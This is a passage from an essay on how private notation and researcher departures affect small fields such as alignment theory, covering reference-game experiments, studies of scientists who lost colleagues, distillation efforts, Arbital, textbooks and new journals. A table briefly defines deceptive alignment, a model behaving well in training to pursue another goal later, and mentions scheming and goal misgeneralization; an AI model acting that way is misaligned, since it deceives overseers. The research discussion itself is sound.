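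Nanda's situation was the reverse of the one Naur worried about. Garcon stayed at Anthropic with colleagues who understood it, while Nanda left with a clear idea of what such a tool should do but without the code. He wrote a new program, as Naur advised new teams to do, and has credited Garcon as the inspiration for its main features. An outsider with only the published description might have built something similar, but would not have known from daily use which features mattered.

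He also helped people use the library. At the time of a February 2023 interview with AXRP, he was working independently and producing resources to help build the field. Other people, including Joseph Bloom and Bryce Meyer, later took over maintaining the library, so it has already survived a change of maintainers, unlike most of the abandoned GitHub projects. Nobody can say how much research depended on its existence, since someone else might have written a similar library.

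### What outsiders still cannot run

Laboratories have since released more of their tools. In May 2025 Anthropic published a library for circuit tracing, which draws a graph of the internal steps that led a model to a particular output. Two researchers on its fellowship programme, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote it with help from Anthropic staff. Users can explore the graphs on the website Neuronpedia, where Anthropic also posted some it had not yet analysed. The company said it hoped others would study more models and improve the tools. Google DeepMind, where Nanda now works, has released Gemma Scope, a large collection of interpretability tools for its open Gemma models.

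These releases cover methods and small or medium-sized open models. The weights of Anthropic's Claude models are still private in 2026, so outsiders cannot record Claude's activations or trace its circuits. In 2025 Anthropic published a detailed study of Claude 3.5 Haiku with many such graphs. Readers can examine those graphs but cannot produce one for a sentence of their own or repeat the experiments in which Anthropic altered the model's activations. Outsiders also lack the software laboratories use to study their largest models, and the practical knowledge of people who work with those models every day.

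Rewriting the software would not solve this. Nanda could replace a tool by himself because GPT-2 and similar models were available to use it on, but nobody who leaves Anthropic can replace Claude's weights. The company has commercial and security reasons to keep the weights private, and those reasons would remain even if it explained every method perfectly. Outsiders who want to check a finding about Claude therefore have to look for the same thing in an open model. If they don't find it, they cannot tell whether Anthropic was mistaken or the two models work differently.

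## Experiments on private conventions and data on lost colleagues

Developers often leave a software project because it is already in trouble, so records of abandoned code can't show how much of the later decline their departure caused. In the history of mathematics, it is similarly unclear whether readers gave up on a theory because of its notation or because the subject was hard. Psychologists can rule out difficulty as the cause by giving strangers something easy to talk about, waiting for them to develop their own shorthand, and testing who else understands it. Economists have looked for scientists who lost colleagues for reasons unrelated to the work, such as a sudden death.

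### Twelve cards and a screen

Most of the psychologists' evidence comes from the reference game, in which two people who can't see each other's cards must match them by talking. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, seated pairs of students on either side of a screen with the same 12 cards, each showing an abstract black figure. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order, and the other, the matcher, had to put theirs in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked, and played six rounds in about 25 minutes, with a new order each time.

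One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and by the fourth round had shortened this to "the ice skater". Across the eight pairs, directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last. Matchers immediately accepted the opening description only 18% of the time at first, but 84% by the end. The pairs misplaced just 2% of the figures, so using fewer words reduced their accuracy very little. The experimenters wanted the pairs to be quick but didn't ask them to invent names.

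Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that two people settle on a name together. The director offers a description, the matcher accepts it or asks for more, and both can then rely on what they agreed. This fits a 1960s experiment by Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer, in which speakers shortened their descriptions only if their listeners could answer back. "The ice skater" therefore relies on an earlier conversation, and anyone who missed that conversation has to identify the figure from those three words alone.

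Hearing the conversation only partly solves this. In *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers* (1989), Michael Schober and Herbert Clark had a third person arrange the same cards while listening to the other two. All three began as strangers, so the director and matcher had no shared past. The overhearers heard every word but still made more mistakes than the matchers, and those who began listening in the third round did worse than those who had listened from the start. A director stops explaining once the matcher has understood, and an overhearer who is still confused can't ask for more explanation or more time.

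Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, studied what happens when an outsider joins later. A director played six rounds with one partner and then six with a second, who had spent the first six rounds in one of four conditions. The table gives averages over eight groups of students for each condition.

| What the second partner did during the first half | Seconds for their first round | Director's words per figure in that round | Seconds for their sixth round |
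| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sat silently beside the director | 70 | 15 | 38 |
| Watched and listened by video from the next room | 128 | 23 | 47 |
| Listened in the same room without seeing the figures | 217 | 46 | 49 |
| Did something unrelated elsewhere | 196 | 30 | 40 |

People who had listened without seeing the figures were no faster than complete newcomers. More surprisingly, the video watchers took almost twice as long as those who had sat beside the director, even though the camera gave them the same view. The directors knew where each newcomer had been, and part of the gap may exist because they explained more to those who had not sat beside them. The experimenters also ran the video condition at a different university, though the pairs there had been just as fast in the first half.

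By the sixth round, all four kinds of newcomer were as fast as the first partners had been. If research groups are similar, a newcomer gains more from sitting in on meetings than from watching recordings, but can soon make up for missing both by working directly with an insider, provided the insiders haven't left.

### How private the shorthand is

In the original games, outsiders had to keep up with a live conversation. In *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) instead let people who had not played read transcripts at their own pace. These readers saw transcripts from online games played by groups of two or six, one at a time and in random order. They chose the right figure 62% of the time, compared with about 8% expected from guessing.

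The readers understood a lot for people who had none of the history. Descriptions from the last round were somewhat harder to understand than those from the first, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. It was clearer in a second experiment with other games. Readers had the most trouble with descriptions that were unlike other groups' descriptions, roughly as one would expect of private terms.

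Readers found late descriptions from groups of six easier to follow than late descriptions from pairs, although the pairs' early ones had been easier. This is probably because someone describing a figure to five people can't rely on a joke that only one of them remembers.

Outsiders also understand a group's descriptions better when they see more of the history. Boyce and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which people understood descriptions better in their original order than in reverse, and better when all the descriptions came from one game than when they came from ten. Similarly, Stedall had to put Harriot's sheets back in order before anyone could follow his algebra. A group that keeps and dates its drafts may therefore help its successors much more than one that keeps only the final notation.

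The figures themselves helped these readers a good deal, because "ice skater" is ordinary English and a stranger can look for the card that most resembles one. Someone who finds an unfamiliar Greek letter in a proof has nothing to compare it with.

### Signs that outlive their inventors

Drawings can lose this kind of resemblance too. In *Foundations of representation*, Garrod, Fay and colleagues (2007) used a version of Pictionary in which one player draws and the other guesses. The players worked from a list that included easily confused items, such as theatre and soap opera, or Clint Eastwood and Robert De Niro, and they could not speak or use letters. When they got feedback, they soon replaced their pictures with a few strokes. Repetition without feedback did not have this effect. A later paper, *Cognitive mechanisms for inferring the meaning of novel signals during symbolisation*, explains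 that the receiver relies at first on what they see and later on what they know about previous rounds. People who had not taken part had trouble reading the simplified drawings.

*Understanding Interactive Graphical Communication* (Fay, Garrod and colleagues, 2003), an earlier report from the same research, reports that partners identified 81% of each other's drawings in the first game and 95% in the fifth. Outsiders who saw only the finished drawings identified 70% of the early ones and 68% of the late ones. The average gap between partners and outsiders grew mainly because the partners improved.

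This average combines results that differed by how people worked. When partners drew side by side at the same board, outsiders found the later drawings significantly harder to read than the early ones. When a barrier separated the partners and they exchanged finished drawings, outsiders could read the late drawings as well as the early ones. People who drew alone, for a viewer they would never meet, made their drawings more complicated each time. The closest collaborators therefore produced the least readable drawings, and two theorists who share a whiteboard every day collaborate about as closely as people can.

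Conventions can also spread beyond a pair. Garrod's lecture slides, *Interaction and communication*, describe communities of eight in which each player met the other seven in turn. Their drawings became simpler and more alike until the community had something like a common language. *The Cultural Evolution of Human Communication Systems in Different Sized Populations* (2013) reports that signs became easier to use but harder for newcomers to learn, and that the increase in learning difficulty was smaller in larger populations. *Style of pictorial representation is shaped by intergroup contact* (2019) reports that drawings from isolated groups tended to become abstract and obscure, while groups that met outsiders kept theirs recognisable.

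Unlike these groups, those in Caldwell and Smith's *Cultural Evolution and Perpetuation of Arbitrary Communicative Conventions in Experimental Microsocieties* (2012) lost members during the experiment. Groups of four had to convey colours using only a black pen, and after every round a newcomer replaced the most experienced member. The newcomers had no lessons, but they watched the others guess and heard whether each guess was right.

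In one group, the first player drew Tinky Winky, a purple character from a children's television programme, to mean purple. By the third round the drawing no longer looked like him, but later players kept copying it in simpler and simpler forms. In the seventh round, the most experienced guessers in 13 of 16 groups identified all three drawings that a member of their own group made for them. They had never met the four people who started the game. With drawings from other groups, players were about as likely to be wrong as right.

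This is encouraging for a research group that loses people one at a time, since its notation can survive a complete change of members if they overlap. But the later players knew only that the sign meant purple, and some had no idea why. They could play the game without knowing, but a theorist who wanted to change a definition would need to understand the reasons for it. Naur thought a program's later maintainers lacked this kind of understanding.

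The games differ greatly from alignment theory in other respects. They lasted minutes or hours, and the players could find out at once whether they had understood each other. Two theorists may agree on a definition and discover a year later that they meant different things by it, but they can write explanations, which the people drawing could not. The experiments also provide almost no evidence about whether private shorthand helps anyone think. The players used it to point at things they already knew, whereas Feynman and Frege designed their symbols for working things out. The games do show that people can develop a language that outsiders understand less well than they do, without wanting secrecy or even a new language.

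### When a co-author dies

Experimenters can't remove a member of a real research team to see what happens, but they can study teams that lose one to illness or an accident. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang compared the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly with similar scientists whose eminent co-authors were still alive. Because nobody chose when these deaths happened, a failing project could not have caused both the loss and the decline that followed.

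The collaborators' output, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. It fell most for those who worked on topics close to the star's. Working at the same institution made less difference, which suggests that losing the star's ideas hurt their output more than losing the star's help with running a laboratory.

The drop of 5% to 8% is an average across the more than 5,000 co-authors of 112 stars, or about 47 per star. Many of these co-authors had presumably written only a paper or two with the star, so the average is weak evidence about the effect on someone who had worked with one other person for years.

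Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell came closer to that situation in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018). They used American tax and patent records to find inventors who had died at 60 or younger, most of them not stars, and compared their co-inventors with the co-inventors of similar people who had not died. Eight years after the death, the surviving co-inventors were earning 4% less than the comparison group, and their patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, was 15% lower.

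The survivors' losses were concentrated in close-knit teams, and a partnership seemed to become more valuable the longer it lasted. A survivor could presumably find another competent partner, but they would need years to build up the same experience of working together. Jaravel and his co-authors also tested whether the death had disrupted the whole company or deprived survivors of introductions to useful people, and concluded that neither was the main explanation.

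Part of what partners develop over those years may be shorthand like that in the reference games, where old partners needed 8 words and new ones 41. Tax records can't confirm this. Long-standing partners also trust each other and know who is good at what, and they would lose those advantages if one of them was lost, even if they had written all their work in plain English.

### The dismissals of 1933

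In April 1933 the new Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome civil servants, including university professors. About 18% of Germany's mathematics professors lost their posts. Deaths usually remove one person at a time, but Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematicians in these dismissals, while many other departments lost nobody.

In *Quality Matters* (2010), the economist Fabian Waldinger used this unevenness to compare how the prospects of doctoral students in mathematics changed at departments that had lost professors and at departments that had not. All the students lived under the same regime, so a general decline in German university life would have affected both groups and could not explain a difference between them.

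Waldinger measured the quality of a department's professors by how often other researchers cited their work. A fall of one standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between a department and the average, made students 13 percentage points less likely to publish their dissertations in a top journal and 10 points less likely to become full professors. The effects lasted throughout the students' careers.

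Established scientists were much less vulnerable. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Waldinger studied the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts. He found no sign that losing colleagues in their departments, even outstanding ones, made them publish less.

The result conflicts less with the studies of deaths than it seems to, because those studies followed co-authors, whereas most of Waldinger's professors had only worked in the same department as the people who left. A professor with a settled subject can continue without a departmental colleague, but a student doesn't have a subject yet and has to learn from somebody what a good problem looks like.

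For a theory in private notation, this means the damage from a departure could be slow to appear. The remaining members may keep publishing at their usual rate for years while fewer students learn the theory, and counting papers might not reveal that loss.

### Outsiders who arrive afterwards

The loss of a colleague also affects people beyond students and co-authors. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay and Graff Zivin, now working with Christian Fons-Rosen, studied 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active. They followed the small subfields in which these stars had worked, rather than their collaborators. They identified each subfield with software that groups papers by content, and compared it with similar subfields whose stars had lived.

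After a star scientist died, their collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. These additional papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited and drew on different earlier research, so the newcomers were doing more than filling gaps the star had left.

Few of the stars had held positions that would have let them block their rivals' papers and grants. Outsiders seem instead to have been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure who was still around. They were also slower to enter fields where the star's surviving associates formed a tight community with shared ideas, or controlled journals and funding.

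A leader's death can therefore help a subject even though it hurts the people who depended on that leader. The overall effect depends on how many people worked outside the leader's circle of collaborators. Suppose a subfield publishes 100 papers a year, 20 by the leader's collaborators and 80 by other people (these numbers are invented). A 20% fall among the collaborators removes 4 papers and an 8% rise among the rest adds about 6, so the subfield grows slightly. If the collaborators write 90 of the 100 papers, which is closer to the situation of a private theory, the subfield loses 18 papers and gains less than one.

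The figures also suggest that many collaborators, who were among the people best able to explain the star's work, switched to other topics after the star died. Their total output fell by 5% to 8% in the first study, while their output in the star's own subfield fell by about 20% in the second. The comparison is rough because the two samples differ.

### Cut off by war, or by vocabulary

The First World War cut scientists off from thousands of colleagues on the other side, and Allied scientists then kept their German and Austrian counterparts out of international meetings and organisations until 1926. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Waldinger studied the consequences in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018).

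Scientists published less during the war for many reasons, including military service. To separate the effect of isolation from these other causes, Iaria and his co-authors compared scientists in fields that had relied on the best research from abroad with scientists in fields that had relied on the best research from home. After 1914, those who had relied on foreign work published fewer papers in leading journals, produced less research that led to Nobel nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The decline was twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%.

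This is a problem for the argument that isolation gives people room to think. The simulations and group experiments on sparse networks suggest that some separation can help, but this case separated communities that had been using each other's best results. A small theory group takes a similar risk if it stops following outside work. If it keeps reading but publishes nothing, it avoids that risk, but everyone else loses access to its results. MIRI's 2018 policy was closer to the second arrangement, although MIRI also expected to get less useful feedback.

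Published work can also go unread if its vocabulary puts people off. Alejandro Martínez and Stefano Mammola examined 21,486 papers on caves, a subject studied by biologists, geologists, archaeologists and others who each have their own vocabulary. In *Specialized Terminology Reduces the Number of Citations of Scientific Papers* (2021), they report that papers with a higher proportion of jargon in the title and abstract received fewer citations.

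The title claims more than such data can support. A paper on the classification of one family of cave beetles needs technical terms and has few potential readers, so it would probably collect few citations however its abstract was worded. Chance did not determine which papers used jargon. An experiment could assign the wording at random, for instance by giving readers the same abstract in two versions, but citations take years to accumulate and depend on much more than an abstract.

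### From thousands of biologists to ten theorists

The evidence on lost colleagues is strong by the standards of social science, but it comes mostly from biomedicine and patents. A departure is probably more harmful in alignment theory. A life scientist whose co-author dies still has textbooks, standard methods and a large profession to work in, whereas an alignment theory group of three that loses a member perhaps loses the only person who can extend its mathematics.

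Outsiders are also less likely to benefit from the loss of a founder in alignment theory. Biologists could move into a star scientist's subfield after the star died because they already had the training and could read its papers. Very few people have the training to do this with infra-Bayesianism or condensation, and nobody outside MIRI can do it with MIRI's private programme. Deference to the founder may well keep some people away from such theories, but the definitions would be no easier to read if the founder were gone.

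The students in Waldinger's study are the closest match to people learning an alignment theory, because they were mathematicians learning from a few experts. They could still rely on the standard mathematics of their time, which suggests that losing experts would hurt students of a theory without a textbook more. But they also depended on whoever was left in their department, while someone learning an alignment theory today can join an online discussion or apply to a seminar in another country, as long as somebody still teaches the theory.

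The studies of deaths may exaggerate what a group loses through an ordinary resignation, because theorists who change jobs can still answer questions. A few become easier to reach. Demski, for example, publicly explained condensation after he had left MIRI. The difference would be smaller if a former colleague had agreed to keep results confidential, since they might be willing to help but not allowed to.

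A direct study of alignment theory would be more convincing than any of these comparisons, but the field is too small for a study that counts papers. Suppose a theorist normally publishes two papers a year, at random times, and losing a colleague reduces this to 1.7, the same 15% drop that Jaravel and his co-authors found for patents. An economist who already knew the normal rate would need about 90 researcher-years of records after such losses to have a 50% chance of distinguishing the decline from random variation.

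## Distillers and textbooks: what they have achieved

Making a theory easier to learn before a theorist leaves can limit the damage. In *Call For Distillers* (April 2022), Wentworth proposed making this kind of explanation a job and described two versions of it.

An independent distiller works from published research, explaining its purpose, inventing new examples and reducing the argument to an intuitive story. An adjunct distiller works with one researcher or a small team and regularly writes up what they are thinking about and why. This saves the team time and lets outsiders see unfinished work, and a good example from the distiller can speed up the research. Adjunct distillers are more useful for work in private notation, because independent distillers can't explain ideas that exist only in notebooks and conversation.

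Wentworth expected few people to have the necessary skills, above all thinking of examples while reading a proof and extracting its central idea. A distiller should also do most of the work of making the research understandable, so that neither the researcher nor the reader has to. He advised adjuncts to write quickly and without perfectionism, and thought their main difficulty would be finding a team.

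Wentworth asked for many distillers, which avoided a problem raised in *Research Debt*, that a single textbook writer would have too much to cover. But Olah and Carter also warned there that non-experts could not do the work. Anyone who can find the central idea of an unfamiliar theorem could probably do research too, and may prefer to.

### A journal for explanations

Olah and Carter had already tried to give distillers some academic standing. In March 2017 they helped launch *Distill*, an online journal for explanations, interactive articles and visualisations, hoping that universities would give authors credit for a journal publication. Distill (2018) reported that the journal had attracted over a million readers in little more than a year and averaged 23 citations per paper.

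In July 2021 Distill's editors, all volunteers, announced a one-year pause that might become permanent. They wrote that they no longer believed in the original plan, because open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared and conservative ones did not change their minds because a journal had published them (Distill, 2021). They had also decided that the main obstacle for authors was the effort and unusual combination of scientific and design skills that these articles required, rather than the lack of a place to publish.

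Much of that effort had come from the editors, several of whom burned out. They often spent 50 hours or more improving an early submission, on top of their jobs, and were mentoring authors whose papers they might then have to reject. They also wrote some of the journal's articles, which critics took as a sign of favouritism.

Spending fifty hours on polish is easier to justify for a popular machine learning topic than for an alignment theory with seven readers. Wentworth's advice against perfectionism seems right for such a theory.

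### Contests and a practicum

Wentworth's appeal inspired some cheaper experiments. *Calling for Student Submissions* (2022), by the student group EA UC Berkeley, offered prizes of up to $2,500 for distillations of alignment research. The contest received 48 entries from 26 universities. Adam Khoja won first prize for explaining Wentworth's research on which kinds of agents evolution or training would tend to produce. Gabriel Wu came second for explaining a paper on small changes to images that make classifiers fail.

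The contest took its organisers and judges roughly 140 hours, or about three hours per entry. The organiser measured its success mainly by how many promising people it brought into the field. Two judges scored each entry for clarity, depth of understanding and other qualities, but nobody checked whether readers learned more from an entry than from the original. A commenter on Wentworth's appeal had suggested an easy way to check, which was to sit next to an intended reader as they read, ask them to think aloud and watch what works.

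A six-week practicum followed in September. According to *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* (2022), participants would meet in groups of three or four, spend two weeks discussing what makes a distillation useful, and then write one. The organisers, who had rebuilt the course from scratch on Wentworth's advice, planned three to five groups, or at most 20 people. SERI MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers, also included distillation in its activities.

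A later reviewer of the appeal thought some of the resulting distillations were great, but had been disappointed by so many that they now flinched at the word "distillation" in a title. Writing a distillation is a sensible way to learn a subject, so most people who write them are beginners. The reviewer pointed out that Wentworth had called for distillers, and that contests and training exercises do not automatically produce them. Poor distillations also add to what Olah and Carter call noise, because a reader who finds five summaries of a theory has to work out which to trust.

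### What became of the distillers

Most of the distillers whose later careers are easy to trace went into research. Mark Xu, Wentworth's example of an adjunct distiller, had written up some of Evan Hubinger's and Paul Christiano's ideas, apparently to prepare for his own research. He had co-written a major report at Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) before the appeal appeared. Khoja later worked on papers at the Center for AI Safety, and Wu did research at ARC. Thomas Larsen, who wrote the 2022 distillation of infra-Bayesianism, moved into forecasting and co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*.

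Callum McDougall came closest to making a career of explaining. He won a $500 prize in the Berkeley contest, helped lead the practicum and then built ARENA, a course that teaches the programming skills needed for alignment research. He later joined Google DeepMind to work on interpretability.

Rob Miles, Wentworth's example of an independent distiller, continued to make videos about AI safety, but Wentworth had noted that Miles's audience was more general than the one he had in mind. Explaining alignment to hundreds of thousands of viewers can provide a living, but a distiller whose subject has only a dozen readers needs a grant or an employer. Wentworth had suggested two funders that distillers could apply to. One of them, the FTX Future Fund, collapsed seven months later along with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

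Status was also a problem. One applicant to the practicum described distillation as their "Plan B if research engineering doesn't work out". Another commenter, who had rewritten a chapter of a handbook on ageing in livelier language and credited its author, worried that academics would see such work as lazy or close to plagiarism. These are individual remarks, but they fit the lesson from *Distill* that a new venue does little to change what institutions value.

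### Arbital

Arbital was a more ambitious attempt to get explanations written. Yudkowsky had the idea for the website, and he and the programmer Alexei Andreev started it in 2015 as a kind of successor to Wikipedia. Each page would explain one concept and list the concepts a reader needed to know first. The site would then put together a sequence of pages for each reader, based on what they already knew.

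The founders worried that a site only about AI safety would never become widely used, so they concentrated on mathematics. Andreev (2018) recalls in *Arbital postmortem* that people liked the plan and "everyone wanted to read intuitive math explanations", but almost nobody would spend time writing them. At its height the site had about a dozen regular writers, who found it very hard to write pages that made sense separately and also formed a coherent sequence. The programmers spent months adjusting the prerequisite system with only about 30 pages to test it on.

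Andreev thinks he should have looked for users much earlier. Someone else associated with Arbital replied that the full design would have given people reasons to write, but that money or time ran out before the team had built those features. The best-known results were guides by people who already wrote well, including Yudkowsky's introduction to Bayes' rule and one by Soares on logarithms. Andreev could not tell whether readers liked the Bayes guide for Arbital's format or for Yudkowsky's writing.

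The Arbital project ended in 2017, and its site slowly stopped working. In February 2025 the forum LessWrong, working with MIRI, moved Arbital's public pages to its wiki. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025) describes the move and estimates that Yudkowsky alone had written about a quarter of a million words for Arbital, mostly related to alignment. The imported pages still have their prerequisites and reading paths, but LessWrong's writers cannot add these to new pages.

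Arbital's explanations have outlasted its software, helped by notes that translate its older terms into current ones. In their reading list, the developers note that Yudkowsky's "context disaster" would now be called "misgeneralization", meaning that good behaviour in one setting fails to carry over to another. Without that note, a reader who knew only the current term might not recognise the page's subject.

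### Is distillation a separate job?

Several researchers who welcomed Wentworth's appeal doubted that distillation was separate from research. One had spent much of the previous five months writing explanations and suspected they had learned more from it than any reader would. They pointed out that someone explaining a result may find a mistake in it, which is original research. Jenner, Lang and Chan's reconstruction of Wentworth's theory was partly research of this kind.

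Another commenter replied that many people who want to be alignment researchers would not be very good at it, and might do more good by explaining. That is plausible for material experts already understand well, such as Bayes' rule, but less so for a half-finished theory in private notation. The distiller of such a theory must first work out what the inventor is claiming, which even Soares could not fully do for Wentworth's work.

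People also worried that a simpler explanation would lose something important, as happened when Warner left the negative and complex solutions out of Harriot's algebra. But a good explanation does not have to leave things out. Several commenters thought "distillation" was the wrong word because a good explanation of a dense proof is usually longer than the original and adds examples, pictures and motivation, as in the book that rescued Freedman's disc theorem.

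According to a mathematician who works in both fields, authors in arithmetic geometry must explain themselves fully, while incomplete explanations are normal in enumerative geometry. Enumerative geometry sometimes moves faster, but it builds up gaps in its foundations that cause a lot of trouble later, and people miss critical points because nobody wrote out the details. The mathematician was mainly criticising a lack of rigour and added that many colleagues would not consider the difference a bad thing.

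A reader may also learn a theory better by struggling with it, and Appel's exercises on infra-Bayesianism rely on this. But working out a proof is a more useful struggle than trying to remember which of two meanings a symbol has.

### "Risks from Learned Optimization"

A successful distillation can also fix a field's vocabulary too early. The best test of this is *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Hubinger and four co-authors, including Garrabrant of MIRI. A newcomer who followed the advice to write distillations began with the first part of that paper and at first found every sentence hard to read. Wentworth replied that he considered the paper itself a distillation, because it set out ideas that many alignment researchers already used. He also thought it was one of the most valuable the field had produced.

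The main idea of "Risks from Learned Optimization" is that training, which searches for a model that scores well, may find a model that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, and that this goal may differ from the one the training rewarded. Evolution, for example, selected humans for reproducing, but people pursue many other goals and use contraception. Researchers had discussed this possibility under several names, including "optimization daemons", which Yudkowsky used on Arbital. Hubinger and his co-authors replaced these names with a set of defined terms.

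| Term | Meaning in 2019 | What happened later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mesa-optimizer | A trained model that searches for options that do well by an objective it represents internally | Many people used it for any trained system that seemed to pursue a goal |
| Outer alignment | The objective used in training matches what the programmers want | Hubinger redefined it in 2020 in terms of models that perform perfectly on the objective |
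| Inner alignment | The mesa-optimizer's objective matches the training objective | Some people used it for any failure to generalise as intended |
| Deceptive alignment | A mesa-optimizer behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different objective later | People confused it with lying in general, and many now say "scheming" |

Experiments exposed a problem with the term "inner alignment". Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran to the end anyway. This looks like a failure of inner alignment, but by the 2019 definition it counts as one only if the agent searches for ways to achieve an internal objective, which its behaviour alone could not show. Langosco and a colleague, Jack Koch, wrote in 2021 that researchers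 were using "inner alignment" in two ways. The team called the failure a lack of "objective robustness" and later "goal misgeneralization". Both terms describe the failure without specifying what happens inside the agent.

Alex Turner made a deeper objection in 2022, arguing that dividing alignment into an outer and an inner problem turns one hard problem into two extremely hard ones. If he is right, the paper spread a misleading way of thinking along with some useful terms, before anyone had established that the division was a good one.

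Still, waiting probably would not have helped. Researchers already had these ideas in 2019, with looser names and no agreed definitions. Because the paper defined its terms, Koch and Langosco could show where later usage had departed from the definitions, and Turner had a definite proposal to criticize. Most of the confusion arose because people picked up the words without the definitions, so readers of the paper itself were less likely to be confused. Writers of later distillations could reduce this risk by marking which definitions are provisional, and by using a plain description such as "the agent learned the wrong goal" when they don't need the technical term.

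### What a textbook adds

A post usually explains one idea to someone who already wants to learn about it. A textbook writer has to choose which ideas are worth a newcomer's time, order them so that each depends only on earlier ones, and use one notation throughout. Textbooks also have exercises, which let readers check their understanding. Before 2025, people learning infra-Bayesianism had to adjust to different notations as they moved between explanations.

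An early attempt at a complete course failed for much the same reason as Arbital. Volunteers at a project called RAISE spent about two years building an online course on AI safety and stopped in 2019. RAISE's founder later noticed that other organisers used existing readings, which was far easier, and wondered why nobody at RAISE had thought of it.

Newcomers can now choose from several textbooks and courses, but most contain little or no agent foundations:

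- Dan Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) covers machine learning, safety engineering, ethics and governance. Decision theory appears mainly as background.
- The *AI Safety Atlas*, a free online textbook from the French Center for AI Safety, has chapters on subjects such as evaluations, interpretability and goal misgeneralization.
- Early versions of AI Safety Fundamentals, a widely used discussion course, gave agent foundations part of one week. Later versions concentrated on methods for current AI models.
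- ARENA teaches practical work on neural networks.
- *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Marcus Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt, is much closer to alignment theory. It develops a mathematical model of an ideal agent that could learn to act in any computable environment, with exercises, and discusses safety near the end.

Hutter and his co-authors could write a textbook because their subject is a single theory, developed since 2000. Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* is a similar but smaller work. Neither work teaches infra-Bayesianism, natural latents and condensation together, so a student who wants to compare them must learn each from its own sources.

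The general courses probably leave out agent foundations on purpose. Many of their students want jobs in AI safety, and most of those jobs involve current models. An author who wanted to include a chapter on agent foundations would also have no agreed list of results to put in it.

### Can a textbook come before a paradigm?

Kuhn says that textbooks follow a paradigm, which suggests that it is too early to write one for alignment theory. But he also says that famous books played a similar role before textbooks did, and one of his examples is Antoine Lavoisier's 1789 treatise on chemistry. It was an elementary textbook, and Lavoisier wrote it while many chemists still rejected his theory. He explains in the preface that he had intended to write only about the naming of substances, but the work gradually turned into a textbook and he could not prevent it.

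The book did much to spread the new chemistry, along with some of its mistakes. Lavoisier listed heat and light among the elements. He had named oxygen from the Greek for "acid-former" because he believed all acids contained it. Humphry Davy disproved this some twenty years later. Chemists dropped heat from the list of elements but kept the name "oxygen", and the false theory behind the name does little harm now.

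This is encouraging for anyone who wants to write a textbook early, but Lavoisier's readers had a reason to learn his language, because he could explain burning and the weights of substances better than his rivals could. No alignment theory has yet solved a problem that most of its rivals' supporters consider important, so a textbook that presented one as the foundation of the field would be more likely to cause disagreement than to resolve it.

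Authors have two safer options. One is a textbook on a single theory, which requires agreement only about that theory and is most useful while the inventors can still correct it. The other is a comparative textbook that teaches the background most of the theories share, such as probability, decision theory and information theory, and then works through the same examples in each formalism. Someone would first have to translate between the formalisms, as Gillen and Chiang did for natural latents and condensation. Covering a dozen theories would probably take several people.

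### New places to publish

Alignment theorists used to have no journal of their own. The organisers of ILIAD, a conference on the mathematics of alignment that first met in August 2024, tried to change this by publishing proceedings. In *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), they report that the first issue contained nine papers and took more than eight months, which they call "silly". Each author was asked to review two papers chosen at random, so they often reviewed work outside their expertise.

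The organisers modelled the proceedings partly on *Distill* and had studied its reasons for closing. For the second issue they planned to pay about $200 for a useful review and another $100 to the reviewer who wrote a "reviewer abstract", the summary that reviewer would have liked to read before the paper. This form of distillation takes little extra work, because the reviewer has already read the paper. They also welcomed papers that organise existing ideas. When a reader proposed a survey of what different fields mean by "agent", they replied that they would love to see one.

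The same group helped start the *Alignment Journal*, which opened to all submissions in October 2026 (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026, *The Alignment Journal*). Kosoy is one of its eight senior editors. According to its statement of scope (Alignment Journal), the journal covers agent foundations and seeks claims whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". This criterion rules out much of the research on current models and suits alignment theory well.

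The journal will consider work that translates or combines existing ideas, even if it isn't strictly new. It also asks for negative results, including attempts at a formalism that failed for a reason the authors can state. MIRI's private programme might qualify if MIRI were willing to describe it. However, the journal rejects surveys "without deep synthesis", so it might not accept a clear summary of one theory for beginners.

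It is too soon to know whether the Alignment Journal will work better than *Distill* did. It pays reviewers, which may prevent some of the burnout, but it doesn't pay authors for the months a good explanation can take. Reviewers may also be scarce, since few people can judge a paper in any one of these formalisms. In October 2026 the journal's website showed four papers under review, which needed nine reviewers in total and had three.

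Other venues are growing too. ILIAD planned for 150 to 200 people at its third conference in August 2026, up from about 120 at the first. IASEAI, an association for safe and ethical AI, published conference proceedings in July 2026. The 58 items listed in them include studies of privacy and of which tasks people want robots to do, so theorists are a small part of IASEAI's audience.

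## Proof checkers and AI models as translators of private work

A reviewer of a paper in a new formalism has to work out what its definitions mean and whether its theorems follow from them. Computers can now do some of this work. A proof checker tests whether every step of a proof follows from stated rules, and an AI model can answer questions about a paper or restate it in familiar terms. If these tools make it easy to read somebody else's formalism, private notation should hinder a field much less than it used to.

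### Putting a definition into Lean

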